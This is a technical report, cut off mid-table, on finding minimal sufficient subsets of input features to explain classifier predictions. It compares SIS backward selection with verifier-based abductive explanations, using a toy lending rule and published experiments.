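# Finding the smallest part of an input that is enough for a model's prediction: discrete search compared with gradient-optimized masks

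## What it means for part of an input to be enough

A subset of an input's features is sufficient if keeping them at their observed values is enough for a machine-learning model to make the same prediction. Researchers in explainable AI look for small sufficient subsets to explain individual predictions, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant. Methods for finding these subsets range from trial and error on altered inputs to mathematical proof, and they can give different answers for the same model and input.

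The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers first compute one or more scores and then turn them into a class. With two classes, the classifier usually outputs yes if the score f(x) is at least a decision threshold τ, and no otherwise. With more classes, it outputs the class with the highest score. A feature is a unit of the input that a method keeps or removes as a whole, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column.

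*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers. An author asks why the system rejected a paper. One possible answer is that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such paper regardless of its other features. This answer identifies two features that were together enough for the rejection. It does not score each feature's share in the outcome, as attribution methods do, or tell the author what to change.

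### What to put in place of the removed features

A classifier needs a complete input, so to test whether a few features, such as page count and font size, are enough for its prediction, you have to fill in the others. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier methods by what they fill in, and distinguishes baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency. Below, x is the input, F(x) is its predicted class, S is the set of features kept, and (x_S; z) is the input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from another input z.

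Baseline sufficiency is the easiest to test. One fixes a baseline value for each feature in advance, collects these values in a vector b, and calls S sufficient if

F(x_S; b) = F(x).

Running the model once, with the rest of the input replaced by a baseline b, shows whether a part of the input is enough, but the answer can change with the choice of b. For language models, a natural choice is the mask token, which many of them are trained with as a stand-in for a missing word. For other data the choice is less obvious. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) uses the mean of each feature, on the grounds that an average input should not lead to a noteworthy decision. In the same paper, replacing features with zeros changed the predictions more than replacing them with means, which suggests that zero is not a neutral value.

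Probabilistic sufficiency replaces the single baseline with a distribution D over inputs. The set S is sufficient at level δ if

Pr [ F(z) = F(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ δ, with z drawn from D.

Part of an input x is enough if at least a fraction δ of the inputs that share its values get the same class as x. One can estimate this fraction by sampling the remaining values many times and counting how often the class stays the same. "Anchors", a widely used kind of explanation for black-box models, are sufficient in this sense. This definition replaces the arbitrary choice of a baseline with an arbitrary choice of distribution, and realistic distributions over images or text are hard to write down.

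Robust sufficiency allows no exceptions. S is sufficient if

F(x_S; z) = F(x) for every z in a stated domain.

The domain may contain every value the features can take. For neural networks it is more often a small neighbourhood of x, where each free feature may change by at most a perturbation radius ε. A single filling that changes the prediction refutes the claim, but establishing it generally takes a proof, because testing fillings is not sufficient unless the tests cover the whole domain. Bassan and colleagues recommend this notion for safety-critical systems, where even one counterexample may matter.

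A robustly sufficient set is also baseline-sufficient if the baseline lies inside the domain, and it is probabilistically sufficient at any δ for any distribution over that domain. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, accordingly treat the robust notion as the case δ = 1. They also report the common criticism that a guarantee without exceptions can force an explanation to include so many features that it stops being informative. This happens for some models but not others. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, shows a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. For one image of a 0, three white pixels are enough, because the network classifies every image in which those three pixels are white as a 0, whatever the other 253 look like.

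### Subset-minimal and minimum

The whole input is always sufficient, but citing all of it doesn't explain the prediction, so researchers look for sufficient subsets that are small in one of two senses. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is also sufficient. It is minimum if no other sufficient subset has fewer features.

Every minimum subset is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set is not always minimum. If a set of nine features is subset-minimal, none of its proper subsets is sufficient, but a different set of two features may be. This difference matters in practice because many methods guarantee at most subset-minimality, to limit computation.

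### Four features, two lists of answers

Take a model with four features, each either 0 or 1, and the score

g = 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 2x4.

The output is yes if the score g is at least 3. This could be a lender's rule that adds three points for a steady job (x1), two for savings (x2) and two for a guarantor (x3), and subtracts two for a recent default (x4). The applicant in question, (1,1,1,0), has a job, savings, a guarantor and no default, so the score is 7 and the output is yes. The baseline is all zeros, which scores 0, so the output is no.

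Under baseline sufficiency, keeping only x1 gives the masked input (1,0,0,0), whose score of 3 just reaches the threshold, so {1} is sufficient. Keeping x2 alone or x3 alone gives 2, which is too low, but keeping both gives 4. The subset-minimal sets are therefore {1} and {2,3}, and {1} is the only minimum one. These results depend on the threshold. If the lender required 5 points, neither set would be sufficient, and the subset-minimal sets would be {1,2} and {1,3}.

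Under robust sufficiency, the free features can take any value in {0,1}. The worst filling sets a free x1, x2 or x3 to 0 and a free x4 to 1. With only x1 fixed, the worst case is (1,0,0,1), which scores 1, so {1} no longer suffices. Fixing any one of the other three features along with x1 is enough. Without x1, all three others must be fixed. The subset-minimal sets are therefore **{1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}**. The first three are also minimum, with two features each.

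| Features kept | Score with the rest at 0 | Lowest score for any filling | Share of fillings with output yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 3 | 1 | 7/8 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 2 | 3/4 |
| {2,4} | 2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| {1,2} | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| {1,4} | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| {2,3,4} | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The last column is the probability that the model predicts yes when a fair coin flip sets each free feature. At δ = 0.8, {1} is probabilistically sufficient and {2,3} is not. {2,3} and {2,4} have the same probability, but only {2,3} is baseline-sufficient, so baseline sufficiency is not simply an estimate of probabilistic sufficiency that takes less compute.

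The feature x4 appears in the robust list but not in the baseline list. The applicant's x4 and its baseline value are both 0, so keeping x4 and removing it produce the same masked input. Any baseline-sufficient set that contains x4 therefore stays sufficient without it and cannot be subset-minimal. This holds for every model and every feature that equals its baseline. Under robust sufficiency, the absence of a default can be part of a minimal set. A lender might explain {1,4} by saying that a steady job and no recent default are enough, whatever the rest of the file contains.

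Baseline sufficiency can also fail to explain a whole prediction in the same way. An applicant with (0,0,0,0) gets a no, but so does the baseline, so the explanation is the empty set. Carter and colleagues accept this. Their method returns nothing when the average input would receive the same decision, because they find it hard to say what in a particular input is responsible for a default outcome. Robust sufficiency gives {1,2} or {1,3}. For example, an applicant without a job or savings cannot reach 3 points, whatever the values of the other two features.

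The two lists differ because x4 has a negative weight. If its weight were +2, the worst filling would be all zeros, which is the baseline, and both lists would be {1} and {2,3}. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proves a general version of this for monotone classifiers, those in which switching a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. For these classifiers, the smallest set of 1s that keeps a yes when all other features are 0 is also a smallest set that keeps it under every filling.

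Real classifiers are often not monotone, and then the gap can be wide. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican who had voted yes seven times, three of the yes-votes were enough if the other four were changed to no and the existing no-votes stayed the same. The smallest set of votes that guaranteed the prediction, whatever the other votes were, had nine. The sizes differ only because the removed votes were treated differently.

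The size of the domain matters as much. Suppose the four features of the lender's rule could take fractional values, and each free one could move by at most ε = 0.4 from its observed value. The score could then drop from 7 by at most 0.4 × (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 3.6, to 3.4, and the output would stay yes with no features fixed. The empty set would be robustly sufficient, so an explanation of this kind means little without its ε.

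Adding features to a robustly sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because fixing more features only rules out fillings, but adding features to a baseline-sufficient set can make it insufficient. If the applicant has a recent default, the input is (1,1,1,1), which scores 5 and still gets a yes. Then {1} is baseline-sufficient with a score of 3, but {1,4} scores 1 and is not. Adding features can also break probabilistic sufficiency. With nothing fixed, half of all inputs get a yes, and fixing x4 at 1 lowers the share to three in eight.

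The definition of sufficiency affects how to check that a set is minimal. Under robust sufficiency, a set is subset-minimal if removing each feature on its own breaks the guarantee. Under baseline sufficiency, that check can miss a smaller set. For example, suppose a classifier outputs yes when its two features are equal, the input is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0). Replacing either feature with its baseline value changes the output to no, so {1,2} passes the check. But replacing both changes the output back to yes, so the empty set is also sufficient.

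### Why not try every subset

Four features have 16 subsets, few enough to check by hand. With n features there are 2^n subsets, since each feature is either in or out. At a million model runs per second, checking every subset would take about 18 minutes for a table with 30 columns and more than 36,000 years for one with 60. The 256 pixels of Darwiche's small digit image have about 10^77 subsets.

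Testing subsets in order of size helps if the smallest sufficient subset is tiny, but nobody knows its size beforehand. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three pixels out of 256, and nearly 3 × 10^17 ways to choose ten. These counts also assume that one run of the model is enough to test each subset, which is true for baseline sufficiency. For robust sufficiency, confirming Darwiche's three pixels by brute force would mean running the network on 2^253 images, even if every pixel could only be black or white.

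### From circuits to classifiers

The logician W. V. Quine faced the same difficulty with a different problem. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* (1952), he wanted a procedure for finding the shortest formula equivalent to a given formula of propositional logic. The question had become practical because Claude Shannon had shown that such formulas correspond to electric circuits, so a shorter formula could mean a cheaper circuit. Quine pointed out that one could in principle test every shorter formula, since there are finitely many, but that there was no method "short enough to be practical".

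Quine's method rests on prime implicants. An implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions, such as "x1 is 1 and x4 is 0", that makes the formula true whatever the remaining variables are. It is prime if no shorter combination drawn from the same conditions does so. The lender's rule is a formula in this sense. Its output is yes exactly when

(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) or (x1 and not x4) or (x2 and x3 and not x4),

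and these four combinations are its prime implicants. They are also the four robust answers for the applicant (1,1,1,0). For another applicant, only the prime implicants that hold of that applicant count. Someone with (1,1,0,1) scores exactly 3 points, and the one subset-minimal explanation is {1,2}.

According to the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), researchers in model diagnosis used prime implicants to describe possible faults in a system before anyone applied them to learned models. In 2018, Shih and colleagues applied them to Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features, and called the results PI-explanations. The same year, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva extended the idea to any model that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, including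 small neural networks. They named the general approach after abduction, the search for hypotheses from which an observation follows.

The terminology is still unsettled. Darwiche credits a third name, "sufficient reason", to Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and uses it only for subset-minimal sets. Barceló and colleagues use it for any set with the guarantee, minimal or not. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reserves "abductive explanation" for a subset-minimal set of features with robust sufficiency, and this report uses the term in the same sense.

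Carter and colleagues took their approach to baseline sufficiency from statistics rather than logic. They treated a removed feature as a missing observation and filled it in the way analysts fill gaps in a dataset. This requires no access to the model beyond running it.

Three approaches to the search come from this work and from the methods used to train neural networks. Backward selection repeatedly removes the feature whose removal hurts the prediction least, then takes a small baseline-sufficient subset from the last features removed. Carter and colleagues call this subset a sufficient input subset (SIS). The search for abductive explanations also goes through the features, but it lets a feature vary only if a verifier, a program that can prove a property of a network for all inputs in a region, proves that the prediction cannot change. Gradient-based methods replace the yes-or-no choice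 for each feature with a continuous mask, a vector of weights between 0 and 1, and adjust it by gradient descent to keep the prediction while retaining as little of the input as possible.

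## Backward selection on masked inputs

Backward selection does not use the model's gradients or internal values, so it also works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a prediction interface. Unlike LIME, a widely used attribution method that fits a linear model to the predictions around one input, Carter and colleagues' procedure does not train a second model to imitate the first. Backward selection also works outside machine learning. For example, the documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the method, applies it to the length of the vector (0.1, 10, 5). With a threshold of 1, it finds two subsets, the 10 alone and the 5 alone.

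The best argument for the method is that anyone can check whether a subset it returns is sufficient by running the model once, which isn't possible for a list of attribution scores. Carter and colleagues also cite findings that many gradient-based attribution scores depend on how the network is built and how its inputs are scaled, as well as on the function it computes. Whether a subset is sufficient depends only on that function, the baseline and the threshold.

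### BackSelect, FindSIS and SIScollection

BackSelect, one of the search's three procedures, orders the features. It starts with the whole input and tests the removal of each feature separately by setting that feature to its baseline value and running the model. It then permanently removes the feature whose absence leaves the highest score, and repeats the process with the remaining features until none are left. Each removed feature goes on top of a stack, so the features removed last end up on top.

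FindSIS starts from the fully masked input and restores features from the top of the stack, one at a time, until the score reaches τ. The restored features form the SIS.

SIScollection looks for further subsets. It permanently masks the features of the first SIS and runs the model on the rest. If the score still reaches τ, it runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on the remaining features. It stops once the score falls below τ. The subsets never overlap because the features of each SIS stay masked.

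The lender's rule from earlier uses the score 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 2x4, a threshold of 3 and an all-zeros baseline. The first run of BackSelect on the applicant (1,1,1,0) goes as follows.

| Features left | Score without x1 | Without x2 | Without x3 | Without x4 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | x4 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 | 5 | 5 | | x2 |
| {1,3} | 2 | | 3 | | x3 |
| {1} | 0 | | | | x1 |

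The applicant's x4 already equals its baseline, so removing it doesn't change the score, and backward selection removes it first. In the second round, x2 and x3 tie. Seqgra breaks ties by removing the feature with the lowest index, here x2. FindSIS then restores x1, reaches 3 points and returns {1}.

Without x1, the other three features still score 4, so SIScollection continues. BackSelect removes x4, x2 and x3, in that order. FindSIS restores x3 for 2 points and x2 for 4, and returns {2,3}. Only x4 remains, with a score of 0, and the search ends with the collection {1}, {2,3}. Checking all 16 subsets by hand gave the same two answers. (The published pseudo-code returns the collection without its last member, which here would leave out {2,3}. This must be a slip, because it would make the paper's own Proposition 2 false.)

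The way ties are broken can also affect the results for real networks. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) noticed that, for one network, the last pixels removed often lay along the bottom edge of the image. When they instead broke ties at random by adding a tiny amount of noise to the scores, these pixels lay closer to the centre.

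### Why the search starts full and ends empty

Forward selection starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the score most. Carter and colleagues chose backward selection instead because features often work together. Suppose a model accepts a document only if it has both a signature and a stamp. Adding just one of them to an empty document doesn't raise the score, so forward selection can't distinguish either from an irrelevant feature. Backward selection removes everything else first, because the model would stop accepting the full document if either one were removed.

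The search also has to continue after the score first drops below τ, because the score can rise again. For example, with τ = 0.7, a classifier with three features a, b and c might score 0.9 with all three, less than 0.7 with any pair, and 0.8 with a alone. If {a,b} is the highest-scoring pair, BackSelect goes from {a,b,c} through {a,b} to {a}, and FindSIS returns {a}, whereas a search that stopped at the first drop below τ would return all three features.

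Carter and colleagues found such a dip for a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images. As BackSelect removed pixels, the network's probability for the class 9 fell below the threshold of 0.7 and then recovered. Stopping at the first drop would have given a larger subset than necessary, with a probability of 0.700. The full search found a smaller subset with a probability of 0.704, and the shape that the network responded to was easier to recognise in it.

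### What the propositions guarantee

Write x_S for the input with every feature outside S at its baseline. An ideal collection S1, …, SK would meet three criteria:

1. f(x_Sk) ≥ τ for every k, so each subset is sufficient.
2. No proper subset of any Sk is sufficient, so each is subset-minimal.
3. f(x_R) < τ, where R contains the features outside all the subsets.

Finding such a collection is computationally infeasible for an arbitrary model with many features, and Carter and colleagues claim only that their algorithm meets the criteria approximately. It still meets the first criterion exactly, because FindSIS returns a subset only once its score has reached τ.

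Proposition 1, which concerns the second criterion, is that removing any single feature from an SIS makes it insufficient. Suppose FindSIS returns ten features. With only nine restored, the score was still below τ. BackSelect had reached those nine by removing the least harmful of the ten, so removing any other feature would also take the score below τ. By the same proposition, the SIS is the smallest sufficient subset among those that BackSelect considered in that pass.

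This is weaker than subset-minimality. In the example with a, b and c, suppose that {b,c} is the best pair and that b and c each score 0.3 alone. BackSelect then removes a first and never tests it alone, so FindSIS returns {a,b,c}. Proposition 1 holds because every pair scores less than 0.7. But a alone is sufficient, so FindSIS returns three times as many features as necessary. If the SIS is small, you can check for a smaller sufficient subset by testing every subset of it. An SIS of ten features has 1,022 non-empty proper subsets, and each takes one run to test.

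Proposition 2, which concerns the third criterion, is that the score is below τ once the whole collection is masked, unless the collection already contains every feature. This follows from the stopping rule. The collection is complete only in a limited sense, although Carter and colleagues describe it as having no additional SIS outside it. Suppose the applicant has a recent default, so the input is (1,1,1,1) with a score of 5. BackSelect removes x4 first, because this raises the score to 7, and FindSIS again returns {1}. The remaining features {2,3,4} score 2, so the search stops. Yet {2,3} scores 4 and is sufficient without x1. The search misses this subset because it tests the remaining features only together, with x4 still unmasked. Seqgra's documentation makes this convention explicit: a sufficient subset does not count as an SIS if the input containing it scores below the threshold.

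The search can also miss sufficient subsets that overlap with one it has already found. If the lender required 5 points, {1,2} and {1,3} would both be sufficient for the applicant (1,1,1,0). After finding {1,3}, the search cannot use x1 again, so it returns only {1,3}. Carter and colleagues require disjoint subsets to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read.

For some simple models, the procedure gives the desired result. In a linear model such as the lender's rule, BackSelect sorts the features by their contribution, which is the weight times the difference from the baseline. The first SIS consists of the largest contributions, and no other subset of that size scores higher. Other models take the maximum of several scores, each computed from its own group of features. If each group reaches τ only with all its features, the collection consists of exactly those groups.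 If the model takes the minimum instead, every group has to reach τ, and the procedure returns a single SIS that combines them. Trained networks rarely have such simple structure, so only the two propositions apply to them.

### How many runs it takes

With p features, BackSelect runs the model p times in the first round, p − 1 times in the second, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 runs, or about p²/2. FindSIS needs no further runs if the program has stored the scores, because it rebuilds subsets that BackSelect has already tested. Finding each further SIS takes another, slightly shorter BackSelect pass.

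| Input | Features | Model runs for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's rule | 4 | 10 |
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 307,720 |
| Small photograph, 32 × 32 pixels | 1,024 | 524,800 |
| Larger photograph, 299 × 299 pixels | 89,401 | about 4 billion |

The runs within a round are independent, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once, but the rounds must run in sequence. Carter, Jain and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds for one 32-by-32-pixel photograph. At the same speed per run, a 299-by-299-pixel photograph would take roughly three to five days, and in practice longer, because each run is slower on a larger image.

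The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, so using larger features reduces it greatly. Dividing the larger photograph into 529 patches of 13 by 13 pixels would reduce the pass to 140,185 runs, but the search could then only keep or remove whole patches. Bassan and colleagues, who train networks to output a sufficient subset along with each prediction, object that SIS and similar methods often have to shrink the input or concentrate on predictions that the model makes with high confidence. The thresholds that Carter and colleagues used in 2019 did restrict the search to confident predictions.

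Bassan and colleagues also show a photograph for which they report that the SIS was not sufficient. This cannot happen if the check uses the same model, baseline and threshold as the search, so at least one of these must have differed. One possible cause is a low threshold. With many classes, a class can reach a low threshold without having the highest score, so a subset can pass the search without giving the same prediction.

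### Ordering pixels by the gradient

Carter, Jain and colleagues kept single pixels as features and made the ordering approximate instead. Their algorithm, Batched Gradient SIS, records the removed pixels in a mask M, with 1 for a removed pixel and 0 for one still in place. The network receives

x ⊙ (1 − M),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This sets removed pixels to 0, which is also the mean pixel value once the images have been normalised.

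In each round, the algorithm computes the derivative of the score with respect to every entry of M. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. The derivative for a pixel estimates how the score would change if that pixel alone were removed. The algorithm then removes the k pixels with the highest values, whose removal should help the score most or hurt it least. With k = 100, a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels takes 895 rounds instead of 4 billion runs of the model. A batch of 32 such images took one to two minutes.

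FindSIS then restores the pixels in blocks of 100 and runs the network after each block, so the result is still a sufficient subset. M never takes values between 0 and 1, which makes this a discrete search that uses gradients only to decide the order.

Unlike the original search, the faster algorithm needs access to gradients, so it does not work on a model that only returns predictions. Proposition 1 no longer holds either, since the last block may contain up to 99 pixels that are not needed for the prediction. The order of removal is also less reliable, because a derivative describes the effect of fading one pixel slightly while all others stay the same, but the algorithm removes 100 pixels completely. Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore warn that the subsets may be larger than those from the original search. Even with k = 1, the two algorithms found different subsets on small photographs.

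### Tests on beer reviews, DNA and digits

In their 2019 experiments, Carter and colleagues compared BackSelect with three other ways of ordering features. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME ranks features by their weights in its linear model. The simplest alternative masks each feature on its own, leaving the others in place, and ranks features by how far the score drops. FindSIS then built a sufficient subset from each ordering in the same way, so the orderings could be compared by the size of their subsets.

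The first test used a recurrent network that predicted a beer reviewer's aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Carter and colleagues trained it on 70,000 reviews, then searched for subsets in separate reviews with strongly positive predictions (at least 0.85) or strongly negative ones (at most 0.45). To mask a word, they replaced its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network, with the average embedding of the vocabulary.

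| Ordering | Median share of the review's words | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| BackSelect | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Single-feature masking | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

When the other methods could use only as many words as the SIS, their subsets often fell well short of the threshold.

The advantage over single-feature masking is modest given the extra computation: a 150-word review takes 11,325 model runs with BackSelect and about 150 with single-feature masking. The advantage over LIME and integrated gradients is larger, but the set-up may have put those two methods at a disadvantage. LIME deleted words from the text to obtain its weights, while FindSIS replaced them with the average embedding. For integrated gradients, Carter and colleagues summed absolute values, so a word that strongly lowered the predicted rating ranked as high as one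 that strongly raised it. BackSelect, by contrast, tends to start by removing words that count against the decision. Unlike gradient-optimized masks, none of the three alternatives searches directly for a small sufficient subset, so these results do not show whether discrete search or gradient optimization is better.

Human annotators had also marked the sentences about aroma in 994 of the reviews. When Carter and colleagues gave the network only these sentences, its prediction often changed a lot. In one review, the predicted rating fell from 0.93 to about 0.62. A sufficient input subset (SIS) was more likely to lie within the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the prediction (correlation 0.49). A mismatch between an SIS and the human choice is therefore not necessarily a search error, because the network may not use the sentences a person would choose.

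The DNA experiment compared the subsets with known binding patterns. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and regulate genes, and many prefer a particular short pattern, or motif. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each with its own convolutional network to predict whether a given factor binds to a sequence of 101 bases. They searched the sequences with the top 10% of predictions in each dataset, masked a base by giving A, C, G and T equal weights, and usually found one SIS per sequence. The subsets from SIScollection matched the motifs in the JASPAR database significantly better than the subsets from the other methods did.

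This is stronger evidence than the subset sizes in the beer test, because nobody used the motifs to choose the subsets. But it depends on the networks predicting binding from the motifs, which Carter and colleagues infer from the networks' accuracy. The mismatch measure also adds a fixed penalty for every base kept outside the motif, so it favors both short subsets and well-placed ones.

On MNIST, Carter and colleagues used their subsets to examine a convolutional network with 99.1% test accuracy, and did not compare them with those of other methods. They altered an image of a 9 almost invisibly so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The sufficient subsets then changed to resemble those of genuine 4s, which made the manipulation visible. Carter and colleagues also grouped the subsets for each digit by similarity. In some groups for the digit 4, the subsets consisted of only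 a few strokes, such as two parallel slanted lines.

Carter and colleagues then trained a second network, a multilayer perceptron, which reached 98.3% accuracy. A subset that was sufficient for one network was typically not sufficient for the other. The convolutional network's subsets were mostly short connected strokes, while the perceptron's were pixels spread over the whole digit. Carter and colleagues infer from these subsets that the convolutional network would more easily mistake other characters with the same strokes for a 4. This is plausible, but they did not test it on such characters.

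### Proteins, program code and embeddings

Later researchers have mostly used SIS to compare and criticise models. *Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets* (2020) applied it to networks that assign proteins to families from their amino acid sequences. For human haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, the subsets contained roughly 10% to 15% of the positions. These positions were scattered along the sequence but close together in the folded protein, around the pocket that holds the oxygen-binding haem group. This suggests that the network had learned something about how the protein works. But the networks' behaviour varied considerably with their architecture and even with their random initial values. The study covered 13,188 sequences and 30 trained networks, and took about 4 billion model runs, as many as one pass of backward selection over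 a single photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, used SIS on models that search for code, summarise it or detect duplicate bug reports. Models trained only on the extracted subsets mostly performed within about 10% of their performance with full inputs. Results were similar for GPT, BERT and XLNet on general language tasks. In one example, the search reduced the query "Read a text file line by line" to "red" and "lin". Li and colleagues take such fragments as a sign that the models do not understand the task. That impression is partly due to the choice of features, because a search that kept or removed whole words could not have returned pieces of words.

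Critical Data's software documentation page *SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets)* describes a version for embeddings, which trains a linear classifier on them and masks their dimensions one by one. If a few dimensions are enough for the prediction, the model may be relying on a shortcut. To reduce the number of runs, this version fixes the masking order in advance by the size of each dimension's coefficient. For a linear classifier, BackSelect would give a different order, because its order also depends on each dimension's value in the input and on whether the dimension counts for or against the prediction.

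## Abductive explanations checked by a verifier

Backward selection returned {1} for the lender's applicant, although (1,0,0,1), an applicant with the same steady job, scores only 1 point and is rejected. Researchers in formal explainability, among them Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, object to heuristic explanations because they can fail in this way. Testing one masked input, or even a large sample of inputs, doesn't show what the model predicts at the other values the removed features might take. These researchers therefore call a set of features sufficient only if a program has proved that the prediction holds for every value the removed features can take.

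*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a model that helps a dermatologist make diagnoses. If an explanation cites only the patient's skin lesions, but patients with similar lesions and a different skin tone receive a different diagnosis, the explanation is wrong and hides a bias. A search that never varied skin tone would miss this, but a proof would catch it if skin tone were one of the features allowed to vary.

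*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) applies the same standard to models that many people consider self-explanatory, such as decision trees. The obvious explanation for a tree's prediction, the list of tests on the path from the root to the leaf, can include features that aren't needed. In one small example tree, a path tests five features, but two of them determine the class whatever values the other three take. In some trees, a path tests every feature even though one is enough to determine the class.

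### Turning a prediction into constraints

An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features with robust sufficiency. To test a candidate set S, the formal methods ask a solver to find an exception:

an input z with z_S = x_S and F(z) ≠ F(x).

If the solver proves that there is none, S is sufficient. If it finds one, S is not sufficient, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the model on it. For the lender's rule and S = {1,2}, the solver receives these constraints:

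z1 = 1, z2 = 1, z3 and z4 are each 0 or 1, and 3z1 + 2z2 + 2z3 − 2z4 < 3.

The fixed features contribute 5 points and the free ones can take away at most 2, so no input meets all the constraints. For S = {1}, the constraint z2 = 1 disappears, and (1,0,0,1) is a solution.

A neural network takes many more constraints of the same kind. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is already a linear equation. The cut-off at 0 is not linear, so the encoding adds a yes-or-no variable t for each neuron. For a neuron with the sum 2x1 − x2 − 1, the constraints are

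2x1 − x2 − 1 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

if t = 1 then y ≤ 0, and if t = 0 then s ≤ 0.

Here y is the neuron's output and s is how far the sum falls below 0. If the sum is −2, then y = 0 and s = 2. The variable t forces either y or s to be 0, which rules out other solutions to the equation, such as y = 5 and s = 7.

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Other constraints fix the features in S, set the range of each free feature, and negate the prediction by requiring some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. The solver must then rule out every combination of active and inactive neurons, and n neurons have up to 2^n combinations. Good solvers eliminate most of these in bulk, but their number is still the main reason such proofs become slow.

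Ignatiev and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) and for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic. Later work mostly uses verifiers built for neural networks, such as Marabou. All of these tools need the network's weights, so unlike backward selection, they don't work on a model that only returns predictions.

### The deletion algorithm

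A single proof shows that one set is sufficient. To find a subset-minimal one, the deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features in a chosen order. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the prediction stays the same when that feature and all those already freed can vary. If the verifier proves that it does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the feature stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation. With n features, this takes n verifier calls, compared with about n²/2 model runs for BackSelect, though a proof takes far longer than a run.

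BackSelect has to keep removing features after the prediction first fails, because removing more can restore it. The deletion algorithm can decide on each feature just once, because robust sufficiency is monotone. Adding features to a sufficient set only rules out some of the ways to fill in the remaining features, so the set stays sufficient.

One pass therefore yields a subset-minimal set. Let R be the final set, i any feature in it, and K the other features still fixed when the algorithm tested i. The algorithm kept i because the verifier found a counterexample showing that K was not sufficient. Later steps only freed more features, so R without i is a subset of K and, by monotonicity, is not sufficient either. Every proper subset of R is contained in R without some feature i, so no proper subset of R is sufficient.

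The following table shows the algorithm on the lender's applicant (1,1,1,0), who needs at least 3 points, in two traversal orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,2,3,4 | x1 | {2,3,4} | 4 | free |
| | x2 | {3,4} | 2 | keep |
| | x3 | {2,4} | 2 | keep |
| | x4 | {2,3} | 2 | keep |
| 4,3,2,1 | x4 | {1,2,3} | 5 | free |
| | x3 | {1,2} | 3 | free |
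| | x2 | {1} | 1 | keep |
| | x1 | {2} | 0 | keep |

The order 1,2,3,4 gives {2,3,4}, and the order 4,3,2,1 gives {1,2}. Both are abductive explanations, but {2,3,4} is one feature larger than it needs to be. The first order frees x1, the feature with the largest weight, which makes all the others necessary, and the algorithm never reconsiders a feature it has freed.

Each kept feature also comes with a counterexample. When the features are checked in the order 1,2,3,4, the counterexample for x4 is (0,1,1,1), an applicant with savings, a guarantor and a recent default but no job. Wu and colleagues return these inputs as counterfactuals along with the explanation, since the verifier has already found them.

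### The first experiments on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They used public datasets with 9 to 32 features and a few hundred examples each. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and were at least 92% accurate on these datasets. They allowed 30 minutes to explain all the examples in a dataset.

To find minimum explanations, the paper uses a different algorithm. Every counterexample changes some features, and a sufficient set has to hold at least one of them fixed. The program therefore proposes the smallest set that contains a changed feature from each counterexample found so far, and the solver checks it. This repeats until a proposed set passes. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. The table gives averages per example with the MILP solver, which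 was faster than the SMT solver on most datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Subset-minimal size | Time | Minimum size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
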